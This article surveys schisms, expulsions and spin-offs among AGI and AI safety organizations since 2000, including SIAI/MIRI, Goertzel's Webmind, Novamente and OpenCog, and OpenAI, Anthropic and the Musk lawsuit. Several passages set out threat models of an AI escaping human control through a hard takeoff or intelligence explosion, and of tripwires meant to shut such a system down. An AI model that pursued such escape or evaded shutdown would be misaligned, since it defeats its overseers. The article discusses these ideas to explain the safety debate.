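# Splits, Expulsions and Splinter Groups in AGI and AI Safety Organizations Since 2000

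## The organizations, and what counts as a split

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do most of the intellectual work that people can, rather than just one narrow task such as playing chess. Since 2000, many organizations have tried to build such a system, to keep it from doing serious harm, or both, and they have often split. Former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, founded Anthropic, which is now one of its main rivals. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reinstated him within days. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, but similar splits also occurred on the mailing lists and in the tiny nonprofits of the early 2000s.

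The researchers who established AGI as a field never agreed on how general an AGI had to be. The computer scientist Pei Wang sets out the competing definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Under one definition, an AGI can solve every problem that people can solve, and the large language models behind today's chatbots look like the right way to build it. Under another, an AGI can attempt any problem it can represent and improves with experience, even if it behaves nothing like a person. Two people arguing about whether to build AGI may therefore have different machines in mind.

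AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simpler, broader definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and notes that it fits awkwardly with how safety researchers talk about their own work. Many of those researchers have the gravest harms in mind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses the term "AI existential safety" for preventing risks comparable to human extinction or worse.

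Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the problem by imagining a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory because its only goal is to make paperclips. Burden et al. call a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This definition leaves open whose values the system should follow, and disputes over who controls an AGI company are partly about that choice.

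### A few small groups, 2000 to 2012

Wang writes that mainstream AI research turned away from general-purpose machines in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard. After another slump in the early 1990s, even the term "artificial intelligence" had become embarrassing. Joshua Fox, who had followed the field since 2005, recalled in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) working for a software company that avoided the term internally, although one of its founders had a doctorate in computer science. Researchers who still wanted to build a general machine held a workshop in 2006, which about 40 people attended. They started their own conferences in 2008 and their own journal in 2009.

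The best-known group concerned with the dangers of AGI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000. It began as a project to build AGI. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose stated on its tax form was at first to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the institute's name for an AGI designed from the start to be reliably good for people. Yudkowsky thought the design mattered so much because he expected a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human to far greater than human machine intelligence, which could leave the first such machine with nearly absolute power.

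The people building AGI and the people worried about it also shared staff. Ben Goertzel, an AGI entrepreneur with a company called Novamente, became SIAI's director of research in 2007. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project directed by Goertzel, launched a year later with a grant from SIAI and a large donation of Novamente's code. Yet the two groups disagreed fundamentally about safety. According to Wang, most AGI researchers expected their work to benefit humanity, and Wang thinks the open problems of safety call for faster research.

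The early organizations had few donors. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of gifts to SIAI in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to build Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match $125,000. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of the early ecosystem and describes its close ties to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to change the human condition. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, says that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded in 2005, started with a small seed grant from one donor's gift of more than £70 million to the university. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* estimates that even in the mid-2010s the institute and MIRI each had a budget of only about $1 million a year.

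The recruits came from the same places too. In January 2000 Yudkowsky posted a plan for reaching superhuman AI to three transhumanist mailing lists, and in February a new list, SL4, opened for discussion of superintelligence and its risks. The website LessWrong took over much of this role from 2009, and SIAI said many of its visiting fellows had discovered the institute there.

Deep learning, the method of training very large neural networks that took off in 2012, ended this intimacy, largely because it was expensive. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever offered, as encouragement, his estimate that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware.

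### Schisms, expulsions, spin-offs and splinter groups

A schism is a departure in which a group leaves over a disagreement and founds or strengthens a rival organization. The clearest example is the departure of Dario Amodei and his colleagues from OpenAI to found Anthropic. Social psychologists define schisms similarly. *When "we" leave "them"* (Wagoner et al., 2019) found, in a study of 284 people, that a schism has two components, the exit of a subgroup and the formation of a new group. A second study, of 261 people, showed that the psychology of schism differs from that of one person's wish to quit.

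By that standard, a person who resigns alone has not caused a split, however public the resignation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of a reckless rush towards self-improving machines (The Straits Times, *'They're playing with our lives'*, 2026). David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team soon afterwards and argued in *The Atlantic* for running AI labs like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Both left as individuals. Musk's departure is harder to classify because he left OpenAI by himself in 2018 but started a competitor, xAI, five years later.

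An expulsion is the removal of a member from an organization or its forum against that person's will. In the autumn of 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The treatment of dissenters may also help to produce schisms. *Should we stay or should we go?* tested a model of schism on 211 Church of England officials who opposed the ordination of women. The data fitted a sequence in which a new norm seems to subvert the group's identity, members feel unable to voice dissent, and they then want to break away. This is limited evidence about AI companies, because the study measured intentions and church officials differ from engineers with salaries and shares. Dyck and Starke (1999), in *The formation of breakaway organizations*, studied 11 organizations from which groups had walked out and traced six stages: relative harmony, idea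 development, change, resistance, intense conflict and exit. The disagreement behind a departure may therefore be years older than the departure itself.

A spin-off is a new organization founded by people from an existing one, with or without a quarrel. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques of clear thinking, spun off from SIAI in 2012.

That separation was amicable, so it was not a schism. SIAI had put much of its energy into rationality, which brought in capable recruits but, in Fox's view, distracted it from the risk of an AI disaster. Giving rationality its own organization let both kinds of work continue. In the same year, SIAI sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a separate organization that teaches people about new technology. Their similar names had confused outsiders for years, and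 Fox remarks that one might have expected a fight over the word. No faction left to pursue a rejected policy, and neither party tried to defeat the other.

Goodwill of this sort takes some work. In *Cutting the Cord*, Wiedner and Mantere (2019) followed organizational separations in England's National Health Service and concluded that effective ones depend on generating two kinds of respect, which they call appraisal and recognition. Goodwill can also fade. OpenAI concedes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that the split with Musk "seemed amicable" for a time.

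A splinter group is a small group that breaks from a larger community and claims to follow that community's principles more faithfully. The Zizians, a circle around a blogger known as Ziz, broke with the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong and accused MIRI and CFAR of betraying the community's ideals. Experiments reported in *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* suggest how such groups form. Commitment to a goal increased people's support for leaving a moderate group to join an extreme one, while identification with the parent group reduced that support.

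### The splits, 2000 to 2026

The table lists the main departures and removals, including amicable ones. The last column shows the reason the parties or a chronicler gave, which may not be the real one.

| Parent organization | Who left or was removed | Year | Successor | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind, an AI company | Ben Goertzel and colleagues | 2001 | Novamente | Webmind ran out of money |
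| SIAI | Ben Goertzel, director of research | 2010 | OpenCog, already running since 2008 | SIAI had given OpenCog less emphasis, according to Timelines |
| SIAI | Michael Vassar, president | 2012 | MetaMed, a medical advice company | To found MetaMed |
| SIAI | Its rationality training group | 2012 | CFAR | Rationality was a distraction from AI risk, in Fox's account |
| OpenAI | Elon Musk, co-chair | 2018 | xAI (2023) | In 2018, a conflict with his role at Tesla; in OpenAI's later account, its refusal to give him full control |
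| The rationalist community around MIRI and CFAR | Ziz and associates | 2019 | The Zizians | MIRI and CFAR had betrayed their principles |
| OpenAI | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues | 2020–21 | Anthropic | A different view of how to develop powerful AI safely |
| OpenAI | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 2021 | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | To work on the theory of alignment |
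| ARC | Beth Barnes and the team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities | 2023 | METR | The two teams did different kinds of work |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | 2023 | None; he returned within days | The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | To pursue safe superintelligence as a company's only product |
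| OpenAI | Jan Leike, co-head of a safety team | 2024 | None; he joined Anthropic | Safety had taken second place to products |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | Activists who favoured civil disobedience | 2024 | Stop AI | PauseAI kept to lawful protest |
| OpenAI | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | 2026 | None | OpenAI: mishandling sensitive information; Balesni: putting safety before the company's near-term interests |

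DeepMind, the London company that three founders started in 2010 and Google bought in 2014, is missing because it did not break away from any of these groups. OpenAI fills half the rows, partly because it is large and has had real upheavals, but also because reporters watch it closely and Musk's lawsuit has made many of its private papers public. A quarrel at a small nonprofit in 2005 could easily have left no public record.

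### How the sources can mislead

Mailing-list archives are the best record of the early years, because people wrote the messages at the time and could not revise them later. But archives contain only what people chose to post, and they overrepresent the most prolific writers. The moderator could also be a party to the argument. For instance, an early list for believers in the Singularity was on SIAI's website, with a notice telling readers to treat the list as under Yudkowsky's personal control. Writers also change their minds. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, so a quotation from 2001 is poor evidence of what he believed in 2010.

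Blog posts and later histories introduce errors as they arrange events into a story. Burden et al. name Yudkowsky as SIAI's only founder and date its name change to 2012, while Timelines lists three founders and dates the change to 30 January 2013. Fox wrote that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had served on SIAI's board. A commenter who had looked through the minutes replied that, because of a mix-up, Kurzweil had not known he was a member for most of that time. Fox then corrected the post.

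Founders' accounts of their own departures are a larger problem, because founders have an incentive to present a lost argument as a matter of principle, while the people they left have an incentive to attribute it to ambition. When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). OpenAI now says he left because he could not get majority ownership and full control. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI also says that Musk meant to build AGI at Tesla. The conflict was therefore real, but the announcement left out the dispute over control.

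Court exhibits show what people wrote when they did not expect an audience, but litigants choose which parts to quote. Musk's lawyers quoted him from the notes of a 2017 call as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI then published more of the notes, in which he asks how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company that would still be essentially philanthropic. The longer passage changes the meaning, and OpenAI has the stronger case on this point. But OpenAI also selects what to show. Its 2024 release of emails has whole paragraphs blacked out, and its web page of "facts and key events" about the case attributes Musk's conduct to jealousy. Most people see the documents only in selections like these, or in digests such as Heath (2026), *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, which condenses thousands of pages.

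Admissions that hurt the writer deserve more trust than other statements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in his journal in November 2017 that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and OpenAI itself published the line. But a journal entry records thoughts the writer is still working through, and the company says this one concerned a proposal from Musk that its founders never accepted.

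Witnesses can be punished for lying in depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial. But they answer questions an opponent chose, often years after the event. Brockman's deposition about the journal became public in January 2026, according to Swift's *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (2026). After three weeks of testimony in Musk's suit against OpenAI, the jury found that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

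Press reports based on unnamed sources are hard to check, and the first ones tend to favour whoever has a press office. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), which drew on other outlets, the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of OpenAI's 2026 dismissals with a company statement about mishandled information and no names, then added the names from anonymous sources. The first day's coverage gave only the company's version. About a week later, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both the researchers' letter and the company's denial that the firings had to do with safety concerns. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also included both versions.

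Some former employees never give their side, and their silence may mean only that they signed a promise not to criticize the company. Companies may require departing employees to make this promise in order to keep shares they have already earned, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a commentary by the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) on *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who had left frontier labs.

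## Build early systems in the open: Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel thinks people will learn to make AGI safe by building early, limited versions and watching how they behave. He also wants the code to be public, so that many people can look for faults in it. SIAI came to favour working out a theory of safety before building AGI. Even so, it made Goertzel its director of research and paid for part of his software project, and the alliance lasted about three years.

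Goertzel and the programmer Joel Pitt argued for the open approach in a 2012 paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They wanted an AGI to learn ethics in stages by dealing with people, somewhat as a child does, and to go slowly through its first rounds of self-improvement, with people closely involved. They also wanted the theory of AGI ethics to advance alongside the software. Their ninth recommendation was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later, which few people at SIAI would have accepted.

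### Webmind

Goertzel's first attempt was a commercial company he founded with a group of friends in 1997. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), a memoir he wrote a week after Webmind closed, he gives the company's aim as "creating and commercializing the world's first truly intelligent computer program".

The design came from a theory Goertzel had developed as an academic, in which a mind is a collection of small, partly independent agents that recognize patterns in one another and create new agents. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), he argued that the best way to build one piece of intelligence alone is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete mind. Most AI researchers assumed that they could solve the pieces separately and combine the solutions. His team therefore ran specialized modules on a shared base program, the "mind OS", hoping that intelligent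 behaviour would emerge as they interacted. Anyone who expects a mind to work this way has a reason to distrust safety theory written in advance, because the behaviour that matters appears only when the parts run together.

Webmind was close to bankruptcy from the start. The family of a co-founder, Lisa Pazer, put up enough money for a few months, and the founders planned to earn income in the meantime from an easier product, software that read the news and predicted financial markets. A *Wall Street Journal* column about the company brought in money from wealthy readers, and a friend's loan then kept it going until the first venture capital arrived. One of the venture capitalists pitched Webmind to other investors as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because even if it failed they could say they had been in on a really interesting swindle. More than once, money reached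 the bank a couple of hours before the payroll checks went out.

Webmind grew to more than 120 employees, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography *Dr. Ben Goertzel*. Its AI team peaked at 50 scientists and engineers across four continents. The company closed on 2 April 2001.

Goertzel blamed the collapse of the market for technology start-ups, which fits the timing. But he also admitted that the market software sold much more slowly than he had expected and that the AI was taking longer than he had projected, partly because he had no experience of large-scale software engineering. These admissions are probably true, since they reflect badly on him. He still wrote that April that the remaining team, if it found money, could finish a first version in 18 to 24 months and enable the program to rewrite its own code within another couple of years.

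### Novamente and the name "AGI"

The core of the AI team kept working, and Novamente grew out of that group the same year. A biographical note, *Ben Goertzel* (2008), describes Novamente as a company of more than 20 people whose clients had included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the CDC, the US public health agency. Its AI engine was proprietary, so Goertzel's work was still not open. He also had a research fellowship at the University of New Mexico in 2001–2002, worth about $100,000. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he says the money came from a foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier later convicted of sex offences, and that Epstein's subsequent gifts to his projects were smaller.

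Pei Wang, Webmind's first paid employee and its director of research, returned to academic work and later wrote the survey of AGI definitions. Shane Legg, a young researcher from New Zealand who also worked at Webmind, took a doctorate in Switzerland and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

Peter Voss, who started the AGI company Adaptive AI in 2001, is sometimes grouped with them. But in April 2001 Goertzel described Voss as a freelance theorist whose ideas he liked, and did not count him among Webmind's staff, so Adaptive AI was a separate company rather than a Webmind spin-off.

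In 2001 Goertzel was still writing about "real AI". Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin, a colleague from Webmind, were editing a book on the subject and wanted a less provocative title, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence", which became the field's name. Goertzel told this story on his blog in 2011 and added that he had not much liked the phrase at first. He had also learned by then that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper on military technology. Voss says he was among the people who coined the term, along with Goertzel and Legg.

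Goertzel gives a shorter account in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), where he refers to the time "when I first coined the term". His 2011 account is more believable because he credits others in it. Gubrud used the term first, Legg came up with it independently, and Goertzel popularized it through the book and the conferences that followed.

### OpenCog and the break with SIAI

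SIAI and Novamente launched OpenCog as an open-source project in 2008. *The Open Cognition Project*, a page on OpenCog's wiki, lists both as founding sponsors and calls SIAI a "major contributor of funding". From January 2008, SIAI paid for a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time developer, Joel Pitt, who later wrote the paper on friendliness with Goertzel. Google paid eleven students to work on OpenCog that summer.

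The software followed the design of Webmind's mind OS. It was built around the AtomSpace, a shared store of knowledge in a form that both logical reasoning and neural networks could use. Programmers could add their own learning or inference algorithms, and a scheduler ran them side by side. The project's stated long-term goal was to speed up the development of beneficial AGI, and its members saw developing "tools and protocols for AGI safety" as part of that goal.

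SIAI's official purpose briefly matched this. Timelines records that in 2007, the year it appointed Goertzel, the institute changed the mission on its tax form to include developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and building a research community around it. In 2010, the year he stepped down, the institute changed its mission again, to developing the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI.

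Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had backed OpenCog, left SIAI in early 2009. Michael Vassar announced himself as president that February, and the institute gave OpenCog less and less emphasis until Goertzel gave up the title. In this account, the parting was mild and came from a new manager's different priorities. Goertzel stayed on as an adviser, according to *Ben Goertzel*, a wiki entry by radical_negative_one and others that also mentions his disagreement with SIAI over the need for Friendly AI.

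Yudkowsky gave a harsher account in 2012, in *new censorship against hypothetical violence*, a LessWrong thread he had opened to propose that moderators delete posts about violence against real people. When a critic called Goertzel a former SIAI researcher, Yudkowsky objected that Goertzel "never received any salary from us" and had long opposed the institute's ideas. He said the involvement went no further than Emerson once thinking it a good idea to fund one of Goertzel's projects.

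Another reader answered that giving Goertzel the title of director of research was confusing in that case. The reader also quoted Yudkowsky's earlier complaint that SIAI had backed OpenCog because critics said it developed no code, and had appointed a professor because they said Yudkowsky had no degree, but that neither step had made anyone take the institute more seriously. Yudkowsky replied that he was willing to call the appointment a mistake on Emerson's part.

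The two versions agree on most of the facts. Someone can hold a title and direct a funded project without drawing a salary, and Timelines says that Goertzel's work at SIAI was limited to OpenCog. Yudkowsky is right that the disagreement was old, but he understates Goertzel's connection to SIAI. The institute paid programmers to work on Goertzel's design, and the Lifeboat Foundation biography describes him as overseeing its research division. Most likely, Emerson had made an alliance that Yudkowsky never believed in, and it lapsed after Emerson left.

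### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel set out his side of the disagreement in October 2010, in a blog essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The Scary Idea is that anyone who pushes on towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel complained that he had never seen a careful argument for this, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

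1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

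Goertzel partly agrees with the premise about random minds. He suggests that great intelligence might bring a feeling of connection with other beings, though he admits that he is not at all certain. But the premise proves little by itself, because engineers do not pick minds at random. A machine that people design and teach could start much closer to human values than a random one would. Whether that is close enough depends on how fragile those values are.

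Goertzel doubts that human values are fragile. They have changed over time and already take many forms, and he expects them to go on evolving together with AGI. His reply addresses a slightly different claim. Yudkowsky worried about a machine that has most human values but entirely lacks one of them. The variety Goertzel cites arose among people, who have much the same brains and bodies, so it is weak evidence about such a machine.

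He grants that a hard takeoff is possible, but thinks it very unlikely before an AGI has clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expects fairly gradual progress up to that point. That would give researchers years to learn from weaker systems. His plan depends on this prediction, which nobody could test in 2010. If it is wrong, the plan fails, because people might be unable to control any system built after the first one worth studying.

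Goertzel does not estimate how likely a takeoff from an unproven design is to be deadly. He says the odds depend on features of AGI that only experiments will identify, and that showing a disaster is possible is very different from showing it is likely. This shifts the burden of proof to SIAI. It is a fair answer to someone who calls extinction highly likely, but a much smaller risk would be enough to justify caution. Most people would want the safety work done first even if the chance of extinction were one in ten.

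A LessWrong reader pointed out another weakness in Goertzel's position. Goertzel seemed to accept that human-level AI had a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" could destroy everything people value. The reader asked whether he was almost certain that his own design would set off a good explosion, or whether he accepted a significant risk of a bad one and saw no reason for alarm. Goertzel declined to put odds on the outcome, so he could hardly claim to be almost certain.

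Goertzel has a stronger argument when he doubts that anyone can prove an AGI safe. A proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, while a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists still revise. It would also need an exact goal, and nobody knows how to turn "friendly" or "safe" into one. Both Goertzel and Yudkowsky had worked on that problem. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AGI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Goertzel's alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, would combine the values people actually have into something compact and consistent, without guessing what wiser people would want.

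These views reflect Goertzel's general distrust of reasoning ahead of the evidence. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with SIAI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser, he called himself "a huge fan of logic, reason and science" but said some people overestimate how far rational thought can reach.

His doubts about proof are good reasons to reject SIAI's remedy, but they don't make AGI any less dangerous. If the four premises are true and nobody can prove an AGI safe, AGI is even more dangerous than SIAI thought, and the sensible conclusion might be never to build it.

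Goertzel proposed to build artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot servants and assistants for scientists, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to build a superhuman machine, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and keep dangerous technology in check. He was willing to consider a pause but thought nobody yet knew enough to choose one. He worried less about a hard takeoff than about malicious people using early AGI for mass destruction. That worry is hard to reconcile with open source, since malicious people can download public code too.

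### Hyperon and the ASI Alliance

Goertzel needed early AGI systems to study for his plan, and after SIAI withdrew he had to find other money to build them. In 2013 and 2014, a Hong Kong technology grant paid six programmers to work on OpenCog for toy robots that could learn and show individual personalities, according to notes in Goertzel's words on LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people. He also became chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, maker of the humanoid robot Sophia.

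In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers can sell AI services over a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The project issued its own cryptocurrency token and now develops OpenCog's successor, Hyperon. Like OpenCog, Hyperon combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which applies rules to explicit statements. Developers write for it in a language called MeTTa, or in a Python-like form that the system translates.

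SingularityNET and its partners presented the first alpha, or early test version, of the Hyperon framework at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025. Goertzel described it to Robotics and Automation News as a place for developers to experiment with deep neural networks, logic systems, evolutionary learning and "whatever else". In April 2001 he had thought that, with funding, he was at most two years from a first working mind. Much of the old programme has survived, though, including the mixture of methods and the public code. In January 2026 IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories* listed a debate between Goertzel and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier about whether increasingly autonomous AI deserves moral standing or must always stay under human control.

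SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in March 2024 with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. The three agreed to merge their tokens into one, based on Fetch.ai's. In October 2025 Ocean Protocol's foundation withdrew its directors and left "effective immediately", according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

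Ocean left the alliance after nineteen months, saying that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all the tokens in Ocean's community treasury. Ocean said it refused because the treasury was legally independent. It also called the alliance slow and more interested in show than in products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this account, according to Forkast, a news site that also reports that the partners had difficulty reconciling their technical approaches. Goertzel was still the alliance's chief executive in January 2026 and, according to DL News, also headed SingularityNET, TrueAGI, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society.

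## Work out safety before building: the Singularity Institute and MIRI

SIAI came to hold that nobody should build an AGI before knowing how to make it safe. Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive since 2023, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. In July 2001 SIAI began work on Flare, a programming language for building such a machine, but cancelled it in 2003. Bourgon dates the institute's turn to the alignment problem to about the same time.

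### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument for building superintelligence quickly that he believed in 1997. Under this argument, if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and no choice is better than any other. If p is the chance that life has a meaning, and V is the value of building a superintelligence in that case, then the expected value of building one is p × V + (1 − p) × 0, or pV. People can therefore ignore the possibility that life is meaningless. They still don't know what the meaning is, so they should build a mind clever enough to find out.

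Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it "should" do would necessarily do it, and that this "should" meant what people mean by "right". But a machine could understand human morality perfectly well and have no goal of acting on it.

He gave up the argument in stages. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was already describing the design a benevolent AI would need. But he still planned to build, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), because he didn't really believe the project could end in disaster. In late 2002 he reexamined his 1997 proposals and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. He decided that only a rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He wrote this six years later and admits that he distrusts his memory of his old reasoning,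 but the end of Flare in 2003 is consistent with the date he gives.

AGI researchers who followed this rule risked losing status. Yudkowsky wrote that when you admit you aren't ready to write code, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon". SIAI also felt pressure to be writing code, which was partly why it was paying for OpenCog at the time.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments under the essay. He wrote that someone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and that solving it will take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful group would lose the race. Another reader replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless the destination is good. That is true of the careful group's own choices, but it doesn't stop a careless group from building AGI first. A third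 reader suggested combining a finished theory with somebody else's AGI, which would work only if the other builder was willing to wait for the theory and the design allowed it.

### The case for waiting

The most compact statement of SIAI's case comes from a critic, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) begins its summary of the case with a machine vastly more intelligent than people, which someone might create within 20 to 100 years. In this argument, the machine will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and it will do whatever raises the score. It will also be able to reshape the world for that purpose, and people will not be able to stop it.

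The next claim, which Goertzel doubted, is that human values are fragile. They are a tiny part of what a machine could pursue, so a utility function will miss them unless its makers take great care. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay imagined an overflow error, a common kind of software bug, that raised the value a supposedly friendly AI placed on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰, so that cheesecake outweighed all its other goals.

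SIAI thought the theory had to be finished first because it expected a fast takeoff. Engineers normally let a design fail, find out why and fix it, but they can't do that if the first failure leaves the machine in control. SIAI expected such a failure because of the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's term for what might happen once an AI is smart enough to rewrite itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next.

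Whether this produces an explosion depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Progress accelerates if the machine's ability rises faster than that difficulty, and slows down otherwise. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that both sides write down their assumptions as curves showing the return on invested thinking, and compare them with evidence such as human evolution and the progress of chess programs. The proposal was sensible, but it shows that the most important premise was still an open question ten years after SIAI started relying on it.

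The economist Robin Hanson had pressed this point in a debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. They discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools for making tools become so good that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains, and he thought a self-improving AI would be on that scale. If Hanson was right to doubt this, many groups would improve their systems side by side, and people would have time to correct mistakes.

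### New leaders and two friendly separations

SIAI changed leaders several times while developing this case. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, moved SIAI from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and started the Singularity Summit in 2006. Michael Vassar became president in 2009. That November an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that two people working for SIAI had stolen $118,803, more than a fifth of the year's budget. SIAI hired her as chief compliance officer a month later and eventually won court judgments against both.

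Under Vassar the institute worked on a wide range of projects. Notes of a February 2011 interview (Open Philanthropy, 2011) describe two staff members trying to publish SIAI's ideas in academic journals "to improve our prestige" and another running a programme for visiting fellows. Timelines adds that SIAI also planned a panel of experts to sort out the literature on problems such as diet and nutrition. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. According to Timelines, he made the institute more professional and improved its standing with donors.

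Muehlhauser also gave up the activities that had little to do with AI safety, including the Summit, which SIAI had launched with Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil used the word "Singularity" to mean technology that keeps accelerating until it transforms human life, around the 2040s. Yudkowsky used it to mean the intelligence explosion, which, according to his website, has little to do with Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

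Each meaning suggests a different approach to safety. Karnofsky, who had watched Kurzweil speak at Summits, had the impression that Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Institutions can keep up with a trend they see coming decades ahead, but they could hardly keep up with a machine that overtakes its makers in a few days. Even so, there was little reason to fight, since Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped start in 2008, wasn't competing to define Friendly AI. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* was delighted by the 2012 sale of the Summit because they had found it bizarre that SIAI gave stage time to people who disagreed with it. But according to Timelines, the conference helped interest the physicist Max Tegmark in AI risk, which led to the founding of the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

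The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) kept working with its parent, MIRI, after the spin-off. It ran MIRI's summer fellowship in 2015, which brought in several recruits, and in 2018 the two organizations held eight workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Another commenter on *The Singularity Wars* said rationality training had begun as a deliberate recruiting method because SIAI could not find enough people who could think sensibly about the future.

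### Karnofsky's critique and the "tool AI" objection

Karnofsky had taken AI risk seriously for years. He said on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off (GiveWell, 2010). But he didn't think SIAI was a good place to send money. He tested this view in 2011 in a long exchange with Jaan Tallinn, one of SIAI's main donors. In the transcript (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn suggests research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave abnormally. Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, joined their first call.

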